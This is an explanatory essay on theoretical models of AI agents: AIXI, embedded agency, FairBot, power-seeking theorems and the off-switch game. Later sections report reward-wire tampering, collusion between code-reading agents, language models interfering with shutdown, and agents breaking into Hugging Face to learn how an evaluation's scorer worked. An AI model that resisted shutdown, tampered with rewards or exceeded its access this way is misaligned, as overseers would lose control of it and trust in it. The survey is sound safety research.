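Several well-known models of AI agents describe programs that no computer could ever run, unlike Schelling's model of a city, which anyone can run with a board and some coins. Researchers study these programs by unbounded analysis, which means working out what a program would do with more computing power than any physical computer could supply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), defends this practice with an example from the history of chess.

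### Perfect chess

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe examined the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and correctly concluded that a person was hidden inside. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess. In a calculation like those Charles Babbage planned to mechanise, each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, the opponent can reply in many ways, so Poe thought no arrangement of gears could determine the next move.

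In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a machine could play chess perfectly. It starts from the positions where the game is over, marks each one as a win, a loss or a draw, and then works backwards one move at a time. A position is a win for the player to move if any move leads to a win for that player, a draw if the best available move leads to a draw, and otherwise a loss. The process must eventually reach the opening position, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

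No computer could examine every possible game. If a player typically has 30 legal moves and a game lasts 40 moves a side, there are about 30⁸⁰, or 10¹¹⁸, games. A computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need 10¹⁰⁰ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

Shannon therefore also suggested searching a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the positions reached, for instance by counting pieces. IBM's Deep Blue used a much more refined version of this method to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Programmers needed several new ideas in the 47 years between, including alpha-beta pruning. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees a draw and is considering another. If Black has one winning reply to the second move, White can reject it without examining Black's other replies. Pruning never makes the chosen move worse, but at best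 it reduces the number of lines to about the square root, which here is still 10⁵⁹, so Deep Blue had to estimate as well.

### From chess to a general argument

Yudkowsky draws a general lesson from the difference between Poe and Shannon, which can be set out in three steps:

1. A program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one.
2. So people who cannot write a program that would solve the problem with unlimited computing power cannot write one that solves it with less.
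3. Such people would gain nothing from a faster computer. They do not yet understand what the program has to do.

Shannon knew how a machine with unlimited computing power could play chess, and Poe did not, although neither could have built Deep Blue. Knowing how to solve a problem in principle may still leave decades of work before anyone can solve it in practice.

The first step, solving the problem with unlimited computing power, can fail when the problem involves someone else's computer. A cipher with a 128-bit key protects a long message from real eavesdroppers because nobody can try all 2¹²⁸ keys. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try them all, and would usually find only one that produced a sensible message. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Cryptographers have found good practical ways to protect long messages with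 short keys, even though this would be impossible if eavesdroppers had unlimited computing power.

Yudkowsky could reply that only the person solving the problem should get the unlimited computer. The first step then works, but codebreaking becomes trivial, since the solver can try every key. A codebreaker learns nothing from that solution, because the limit on computation was the whole difficulty.

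The third step also needs a qualification, because people can produce a working program without understanding it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that current training methods produce AI systems whose thinking even their designers often cannot follow, except by reading the text the systems write as they reason. If programmers can score success, as they can in chess, they can train a program to succeed without understanding how it works. Yudkowsky is concerned with aims that nobody knows how to score, such as behaving well towards people. In his view, no one could write a program that reliably did this, even with a computer larger than the universe.

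Yudkowsky also warns about several pitfalls, one of which is assuming away the hard part. For example, a theorist might propose that an AI agent could trust a more capable successor it has designed by simulating the successor exactly. The agent would then have to be larger than its successor, so the proposal doesn't cover successors that are more capable than the agent. He suggests turning this objection into a new requirement, in this case that the agent must be able to approve a successor without predicting everything it will do.

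Another pitfall is to hide the hard part of the problem in an undefined term. A paper could state that the ideal chess program picks the move with the greatest goodness, and give goodness a Greek letter, but a programmer wouldn't know how to calculate it. Finally, nobody can run a program that needs unlimited computing power, so mistakes that a test would reveal can go unnoticed.

### AIXI

The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It combines decision theory with a universal method of prediction invented by Ray Solomonoff. AIXI takes an action, then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. This repeats for a lifetime of m steps. AIXI does not know what produces its percepts, so it considers every program that could. At step k it chooses

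aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × w

where w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ

It is easiest to read from the end:

- U is a universal Turing machine. The condition on q picks out the programs that would output the percepts e₁ to eₘ if AIXI took the actions a₁ to aₘ. Each of these programs is a possible world. A program that contradicts what AIXI has already seen drops out.
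- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight. This makes simple worlds more likely than complicated ones.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life.
- Each Σ on the first line adds up the results for all the percepts that could come next, and each max picks the best action at that point. The arg max at the front returns the action to take now.

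The alternating steps resemble Shannon's search through a game of chess, except that they use a weighted average over what the world might do instead of the opponent's best reply.

For example, suppose only two programs fit the history so far, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. AIXI can press a left button, which gives a reward of 1 under both programs, or a right button, which gives nothing under the shorter program and 5 under the longer one. With one step left, it presses the left button, because the right one gives only 5/9 on average. With ten steps left, it tries the right button once, then keeps pressing whichever button is better. This plan gives a total reward of 13.6 on average, compared with 10 for always pressing left. AIXI therefore explores when doing so increases its expected total reward, even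 though its formula has no separate term for exploration.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that lists Hutter among its contributors, explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher average reward across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight. Other agents can still do better in particular worlds.

The definition relies on some severe idealisations, the most obvious being that AIXI can complete a calculation that no program can carry out, even slowly. To find out whether q will output a certain percept, AIXI may have to determine whether q ever stops computing, which is the halting problem again. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

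AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. Nothing that happens in the world can overwrite the rule AIXI uses to choose its actions. AIXI considers only computable worlds, and none of them can contain AIXI because it is not computable itself.

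The choice of U matters too. If translating programs from one universal machine to another takes an extra 100 bits, the weights can change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. With enough data, AIXI's predictions recover from a poor choice of U, but its actions may not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on dogmatic beliefs. An agent may start out convinced that any departure from its routine will be catastrophic. Keeping to the routine is then optimal by its own weights, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the belief.

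### What the exact definition exposed

The formula is precise enough for critics to work out how AIXI would go wrong. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that can drop an anvil on its own head. AIXI can consider worlds in which the rewards stop when the anvil lands, or in which its actions have no effect afterwards. But the formula takes a maximum over actions at every later step, so AIXI always assumes that it will still be choosing the best action. No program q can describe an anvil, or a drug, that changes how AIXI chooses, because AIXI's choices are computed outside q.

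A theorist could add a term for the harm an action does to the agent's own workings. Unless the theorist could also say how to calculate that harm, this would again hide the hard part in an undefined term.

The other flaw concerns the reward, which is just a number in the percept. Suppose AIXI's makers send a reward down a wire whenever they are pleased. In some of the worlds AIXI considers, the reward depends on the makers' approval, and in others it depends on the signal in the wire, whoever sends it. These worlds produce identical percepts until someone tampers with the wire. As with the two buttons, if AIXI expects to live long enough, it may do better by tampering once to find out which kind of world it is in. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose.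 The paper extends AIXI to goals other than reward.

Yudkowsky values AIXI partly because it made such criticism possible. If someone predicts that a vaguely described AI will misbehave, a defender can reply that its designer never meant it to work that way. Nobody can say this about AIXI, because its formula determines what it would do. But real systems may not share AIXI's flaw. Levine notes that a system trained with rewards often does not seek reward after deployment.

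### Agents inside their world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), contrast two imaginary characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game and can hold in his mind every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no clear boundary where observations come in and actions go out, and she is too small to store an accurate model of everything around her. She is also made of the same sort of parts as the rest of the world, so she can reason about and improve herself, but her own parts can also work against her.

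Even "the best action" is hard to define for Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the $5 if it proves that doing so is better, and otherwise takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

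The reason is a theorem proved by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that "P is provable" implies P, then it can prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". Suppose P were provable. The agent would find the proof and take the $5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if P is provable, it is true. The agent's formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

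More computing power does not always help, since an agent that gave up early would have taken the $10. Demski and Garrabrant add that making the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour often fails to solve the problem. The agent may expect to take the other note only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, and so associate that note with all the other effects of the damage.

### Embedded versions of AIXI

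Researchers have since made progress on putting AIXI inside its world. The most successful approach uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It answers at random when a program would do the opposite of whatever it predicts, which avoids the contradiction found in the halting problem. An AIXI that uses the oracle can consider worlds that also use it, including worlds that contain other agents of its own kind.

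*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to solve an old problem in game theory. A player who is learning about the others needs beliefs that give some probability to what they actually do. But what they do depends on their own beliefs about that player, and so on without end. The paper constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. A computer can approximate all of this to any accuracy, but it cannot compute how accurate its approximation is at any point.

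Wyeth and Hutter consider a simpler idea, letting AIXI predict its own actions as part of the same sequence as its percepts. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail even in a trivial world where each percept copies the action before it. But their proof supposes that an adversary picks the actions, and they do not know whether the agent would ever pick such actions itself. They also show that a standard adjustment to the probabilities lets the agent learn any world without randomness. The exact definitions thus allowed researchers to test the critics' claims as well as AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter prefer the version with a reflective oracle, but note that it still assumes unlimited computation and leaves unclear how the agent would handle improving itself.

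Meulemans and colleagues combine self-prediction with an oracle of this kind. Their agent treats its own choices as evidence about similar agents. If it plays against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to do whatever it does, so it can cooperate where classical game theory recommends betrayal. Treating its choices as evidence can also make dogmatic beliefs worse, because the agent may conclude from its own unusual action that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of behaving, some set of beliefs makes that behaviour look best. Training a neural network to predict as well as their ideal agent remains an open problem.

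*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces an agent that learns directly how much reward its actions bring, without modelling the world. Its behaviour eventually comes close to optimal, provided its hypotheses include the truth, which reflective oracles can again ensure.

None of these agents is a practical design. Genewein and colleagues say that algorithms can approximate the original AIXI and improve as they get more computing power, but that the simplest ones need rapidly growing resources for steady gains. They add that Hutter's theory is not what mainly drives modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which does not tell anyone how to build a combustion engine. Even so, an engineer can calculate Carnot's ceiling from two temperatures and see how far an engine falls short. The corresponding ceiling for agents is AIXI's own average reward, which is incomputable, so nobody can measure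 a real system's shortfall in this way. (Philosophers also dispute whether ideal rationality is a coherent limit for real agents to approach.)

### Logical induction

An agent with unlimited computing power could calculate any digit of π, so it would never have to guess one. Real reasoners do have to guess, and standard probability theory gives them little help because it assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to any claim the axioms already settle. Their uncertainty comes entirely from limited computation, so a theory of it has to include that limit.

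Logical induction, which Garrabrant and several colleagues proposed in 2016, uses an imaginary market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Each day, the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement, which serves as its probability, while a slow process adds to a list of proven theorems. A market is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. This condition applies only to traders whose daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

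Suppose the market keeps pricing statements such as "this digit of π is 7" at 0.30, for digits too far along to calculate in time. If a tenth of them turn out true, a trader who sells every one receives 0.30 and pays out 0.10 on average. The profit of 0.20 per statement would add up without limit, which cannot happen with a logical inductor. Its prices must therefore settle near 0.10 unless there is a quick way to find the digits.

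Unlike AIXI, a logical inductor is computable, but the known way to build one has to keep track of ever more traders and is far too slow to use. The definition also constrains prices only in the long run, not on any particular day, so an inductor could be badly wrong for a very long time.

### FairBot and the length of a proof

Löb's theorem, which leads Demski and Garrabrant's agent to take the smaller banknote, can also help two programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would then defect against a copy with one extra space.

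FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. To see why, let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, both will find a proof and cooperate, so P is true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and both FairBots cooperate. As long as the system proves only true statements about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Levine, who sets out the argument, warns that AI agents that can read each other's code might also use this ability to collude against the people they work for.

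FairBot is another unbounded program, because it searches through proofs of any length. The mathematician Andrew Critch proposed a version that gives up after proofs of k symbols. Two copies of it cooperate if k is large enough, but nobody knows how large that is. This is the first open problem in Levine's survey, which asks how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof that "P is provable" implies P. If the length grows only as a fixed power, and someone finds the constants, the argument would give a value of k that is large enough, instead of only showing that one exists. For a program of 1,000 symbols, a proof whose length grew with the square of the program's would have about a million symbols. If the length doubled with each extra symbol, the proof would have about 10³⁰¹ symbols. Levine suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak formal system, and using a computer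 to find the smallest k at which they cooperate.

A short proof could still be hard to find. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, so a program that tried them one by one would not reach even a 100-symbol proof in time. Checking a proof that someone else supplies is much easier. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised games of this kind in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and have automated the writing of cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. This partly answers the worry about code that cannot be run, since a computer can check a proof about FairBot without running FairBot.

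Other researchers replace the proof with a simulation. A program can run its opponent's code and copy what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each must occasionally act without simulating, for example by cooperating outright 5% of the time. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 levels on average, and since it ends in cooperation, both programs cooperate. They need no proof and little computing power, but an opponent that always defects will exploit them 5% of the time.

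## Theorems about power-seeking and what trained systems do

Unlike AIXI, which is a single ideal agent, the power-seeking theorems cover agents with many different goals. They are probably the best-known attempt to prove something about AI agents that nobody has built. They grew out of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to cure cancer will both fail if someone switches them off too early, so each has a reason to stay on. Steve Omohundro argued along these lines in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in 2012. Sceptics answered that such worries come from imagining AI systems as people.

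Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replied with a proof that assumes no human-like drives at all.

### Shutdown or a junction

Suppose an agent has two possible actions. One shuts it down for good. The other takes it to a junction, where it picks one of three outcomes and stays there. Each of the four outcomes has a reward, and the agent cares only about the reward of the one it ends up in.

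If the four rewards are drawn independently and at random from the same range, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four outcomes lie beyond the junction, so an agent that always reaches the best outcome will avoid shutdown three times in four, even though it gets no reward for survival itself.

The result also holds without the random draw. Any four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and an outcome beyond the junction gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" to mean most rearrangements of any given reward function. They weight every rearrangement equally, but acknowledge that some may be likelier in practice.

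The proof starts with any assignment of rewards that makes shutdown the best outcome, and exchanges shutdown's reward with that of an outcome beyond the junction. The agent then prefers the junction. Three outcomes lie beyond the junction and each swap gives a different assignment, so every assignment that favours shutdown has three counterparts that favour the junction.

### The general theorem

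The general result concerns Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Such a process has a finite list of states, a list of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action in each state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

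The theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes for an agent. Each outcome is a single state that the agent stays in or a cycle of states that it repeats for ever. The first set must contain a copy of the second, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. In the example, swapping "shutdown" with any outcome beyond the junction does this. The outcomes in the two sets must also share no states with the agent's other serious options. If both conditions hold, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first set as favour the second.

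A guarantee of "at least as many" is weaker than a ratio of three to one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a condition that guarantees a ratio. If n different rearrangements each turn a preference for the smaller set into one for the larger, and never produce the same result twice, the larger set is preferred at least n times as often.

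This version of the theorem also assumes an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. The result changes if the agent gives later rewards less weight, because passing through the junction takes a step. Suppose each step's reward counts for a fraction γ of the reward one step earlier, and all the rewards, including one for the junction itself, are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The junction is then the better choice with probability 1/2 + γ/4. An agent that cares only about the next step (γ = 0) avoids shutdown 50% of the time. The figure is 62.5% when γ is 0.5, and it approaches 75% as γ approaches 1.

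Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, it is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (best value obtainable from s − reward at s)

where the average runs over reward functions. Subtracting the reward at s removes the credit for where the agent already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

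The choice that gives more power in this sense is usually the better one, but not always. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post in which Turner explains the theorems, describes an environment with two branches. One ends at once, and the other leaves one more step to take. For a particular reward distribution and value of γ, the branch that ends at once is optimal with a probability of about 91%.

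None of this depends on what the states are, just as Ashby's solution for the haunted house didn't depend on what ghosts are. It is a class-wide theorem about optimal agents that see the whole state of a finite environment. The word "most" is informative about these agents only if nobody has chosen their rewards carefully.

### Agents that are not optimal

Optimal behaviour is infeasible in most realistic environments. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replace optimality with a condition they call retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable from A to B if, whenever its settings lead to A, some rearrangement of the settings leads to B instead. The settings might be the rewards that a programmer supplies to a training process.

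An agent that picks one of the four outcomes at random meets the condition trivially, since it ends up beyond the junction three times in four whatever the rewards are. An agent that always shuts down does not meet it, because changing its rewards never changes what it does. Neither agent is optimal, so the tendency to avoid shutdown does not depend on optimality as such.

Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to get past deadly traps and gather treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room. Because it never finds the items elsewhere, changing their rewards can't make it leave, so it is not retargetable in this respect. Suppose a better algorithm could explore three more rooms and reach a sword. If it still stayed in the first room, the key there must carry a higher reward than the sword,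 and swapping the two rewards would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since much of an algorithm's usefulness comes from being able to train a system for many different tasks.

If they are right, the error from assuming optimality shrinks as systems improve, just as the error from ignoring a spring's mass shrinks with the mass. They conjecture, but have not proved, that when a procedure approaches optimality step by step, the tendency will appear after some finite number of steps "under rather mild conditions". Their treatment of the game is partly informal, and they describe the link from the game to the real world as speculation.

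Relaxing the assumption of a known environment has a similar effect. An agent that cannot tell which of its two actions leads to the junction will avoid shutdown only half the time, whatever its goals. Randomness causes a different problem, because irregular probabilities can break the exact match between two sets of outcomes. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets to future work, so it is still unclear what happens to a system that nearly belongs to the class.

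### What to count

The result also depends on what the rewards are attached to. Suppose that in Montezuma's Revenge the player has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down the ladder at once. An agent that values outcomes will usually climb down, because climbing down leads to most of the possible outcomes. But if the rewards are attached to actions and the agent takes the action with the highest reward, it will die under four in five rearrangements of the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli use this example to separate two kinds of retargetability, and they regard the kind that concerns actions as less worrying and less useful.

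In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the same weakness to argue against the theorems. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can move about freely but never leave. If Dreamland has six states in the example above, the best of the nine outcomes is in Dreamland two times in three. The theorem would then imply that the agent would usually choose to enter Dreamland and stay there.

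Thorstad argues that if defenders of the theorem accept the conclusion, engineers have an easy remedy for power-seeking. If they instead object that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, they concede that the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent wants.

The second answer is surely right, but someone who thinks advanced agents will avoid shutdown can still argue that their goals will concern the world outside, which varies far more between possible futures than Dreamland does. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what goals agents will have, and the theorem was supposed to work without any such claim.

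### Goals that somebody chose

Treating all rearrangements alike is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals, but developers know something about them because they choose the rewards and the training data. Turner and colleagues concede this but add that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

Thorstad further argues that because an agent acts on the values it has, rearrangements of those values could matter only if the agent might easily have ended up with one of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but a slightly different upbringing would not have given him those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would mean that most rearrangements make him a criminal, but he would be no more likely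 to become one.

In the junction example, suppose developers make shutdown the most rewarding outcome 95% of the time. The agent then accepts shutdown 95% of the time, whether there are three outcomes beyond the junction or three thousand. How often it accepts shutdown depends on the developers' success rate, which the theorem gives no way to estimate.

This objection seems to me decisive against reading "most reward functions" as a forecast, but it does not show that developers will succeed. Thorstad thinks capable systems can learn enough about morality to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity, and he gives examples of language models reasoning sensibly about moral questions. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model suggested sensible strategies and refused to consider giving everyone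 tumours to speed up the research. Refusing is better than agreeing, but a system's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do if it had the power to act.

### Tarsney's random agents

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to preserve what is true in instrumental convergence while assuming less than Turner. Turner's agents collect rewards step by step in a Markov decision process. Tarsney's agents move through a decision tree, where each branch depends on choice or chance, and they can value the final outcomes in any way. He still assumes that they maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

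He also needs a precise way to express ignorance about goals. A random agent, in his sense, gets its values from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- Exchanging the values of any outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged.
- Every region of possible values has some probability, however small.
- The agent almost certainly cares about something, so it does not value all outcomes equally.

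Power here is the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first position, because the extra lottery is best for some agents and having it available harms none. If the first position extends the range in every direction, a random agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some risk or loss to get there.

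Survival is Tarsney's main application. A dead agent can produce only one lottery, the result of doing nothing, and he supposes that a surviving agent could produce the same lottery by remaining idle. He calls this an idealisation, and it can fail. If people switch a system off, they may replace it with another, which they might not do if it stayed on and did nothing. Survival then closes off one possible future as well as keeping others open, so this result no longer applies.

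Few real choices offer strictly more of everything. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do, and proves weaker results for these comparisons. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can work for all random agents. A case with four outcomes shows why. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving equal chances of the other three. In another, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can obtain.

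| Agent's values | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome's probability |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, because it only wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the second. Which choice is more common depends on which sort of agent is more common, and Tarsney's three conditions don't determine that. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about where the agent's goals come from.

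One exception that matters for AI is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For every agent of this kind, it is at least as good as any other position, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence will be more informative about agents with a good chance of almost total control, and may not be very informative about agents in a crowded world where seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources.

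Tarsney's result and Turner and Tadepalli's show that the original theorem's conclusion does not depend on the reward structure or on perfect optimality. But all three papers assume that an agent's possible goals can be treated symmetrically, so their agreement cannot support that assumption.

### From more power to catastrophe

People cite these theorems because of a larger argument that advanced AI could permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad holds that this argument needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

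Thorstad separates this from two more modest claims, that power would help many agents achieve their goals and that many agents would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Hardly anyone seeks world domination.

A proof that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown leaves these gaps open. It bears more directly on a later question, whether people could stop a system already trying to take control. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad, following the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

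The definitions of power widen the gap. In Tarsney's example, several friends ordering a pizza together happen to want the same toppings, but each would go along with anything another suggested. By his definition, each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. When agents' goals conflict, Tarsney thinks that gaining power must at least partly involve taking it from others, but he leaves the conditions for this to future work.

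Thorstad examines Turner and colleagues' theorem in detail and expects much of his criticism to apply to the theorems that build on it. Tarsney's paper gives Thorstad little to object to because it defends a smaller claim. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI agents are anything like random, and that these agents may have values that make them uninterested in power. He also points out that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is fair, but neither his theorems nor Turner's show that the chance is that high.

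### What training does with a reward

In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the top of his post. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" and said it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do.

His reason is that a reward does not normally describe what the trained system wants. During training, the reward determines how an algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters. The resulting system may seek reward, pursue other aims that happened to earn reward in training, or have only a set of habits. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for opening chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The optimal policy for the researchers' reward function would have opened chests. Another agent, trained to harvest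 trees where there were many, learned to cut them down as fast as possible and then destroyed the forest in new surroundings.

The key collector was competently pursuing a different aim, which is a more serious problem than falling slightly short of optimal. More training of the same kind might have brought an imperfect chest opener closer to the ideal. But a theorem about the optimal policies for a reward function does not even approximately describe a system whose aims differ from that function.

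Turner and Tadepalli suggest a way to keep part of the result. A highly capable system might come to plan towards goals it represents internally, and different rewards in training might produce different internal goals. The counting argument would then apply to those goals. Only experiments can show whether training produces such planners and how widely their goals vary.

### What the behaviour of real systems confirms

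Some language models' behaviour has resembled that of the theorem's agents. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, reported that several models sometimes interfered with a mechanism meant to switch them off before they had finished a task. How often they did so depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

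Both cases count against the view that only a person with human drives would resist being switched off or seize access to things. The Hugging Face agents' behaviour looks instrumental in the ordinary sense, since access to someone else's computers was apparently a means to an end unrelated to power. But a claim about most goals needs evidence from agents with many different goals, and agents that all face the same evaluation provide very little of that.

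A system may also avoid shutdown for several reasons. It might have worked out that it cannot finish its task if it is off, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. Its training might have rewarded getting round obstacles to finishing a task, so that it treats a shutdown warning like any other error message. It might have received conflicting instructions, one to complete the work and one to allow the shutdown, and prioritised the wrong one. Or it might be imitating the many stories in its training data about machines that resist being switched off. An observer would see the same behaviour in all four cases, just as strong prejudice and the mild preferences in Schelling's model can produce the same pattern of segregation in a city.

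The sensitivity to instructions does not settle the matter either. If a clear order to accept shutdown reduces the resistance, the models may have misunderstood what people wanted. But the order may equally have given a planning agent a new goal, for which staying on is no longer useful. (Designs that try to make agents accept shutdown whatever their other goals are a separate subject.)

An experiment could match the theorem more closely by giving a system many unrelated goals, chosen without regard to shutdown, and varying how many distinct outcomes remain available if it stays on. In the idealised example, raising the number of outcomes beyond the junction from three to nine raises the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown from 75% to 90%. Neither a trained habit of finishing tasks nor imitation of stories gives a reason to expect that rise. If the system avoided shutdown more often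 as the number of outcomes grew, that would be evidence for the counting argument over those two explanations. If the rate stayed the same, the system might still be dangerous, but for reasons that the theorem does not describe.

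## Shutdown and oversight schemes analysed before they were built

The containment theorem and the power-seeking theorems are warnings about machines in general. Some researchers have instead described a particular arrangement that should keep an advanced AI system under human control, proved that it works under ideal conditions, and then relaxed those conditions to see which ones it needs. Three such arrangements are a robot that is unsure what people want, an agent with gaps in its preferences, and a debate between two AI systems in front of a weaker judge.

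### The off-switch game

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up a robot's reason to avoid shutdown as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, asked whether a robot would still have that reason if it wanted whatever the human wants but was unsure what that is.

In the off-switch game, a robot has a plan worth some amount U to a human. Only the human knows U. The robot can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

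A rational human allows the plan if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so waiting produces U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting always produces U and switching off always produces 0, so waiting is at least as good as either on average. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better on average than both, because it avoids the harm that acting would sometimes do and keeps the benefit that switching off would sometimes lose.

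Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, while waiting for the human is worth 6, because the human allows a good plan and stops a bad one. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its switch alone, even without a rule about switches.

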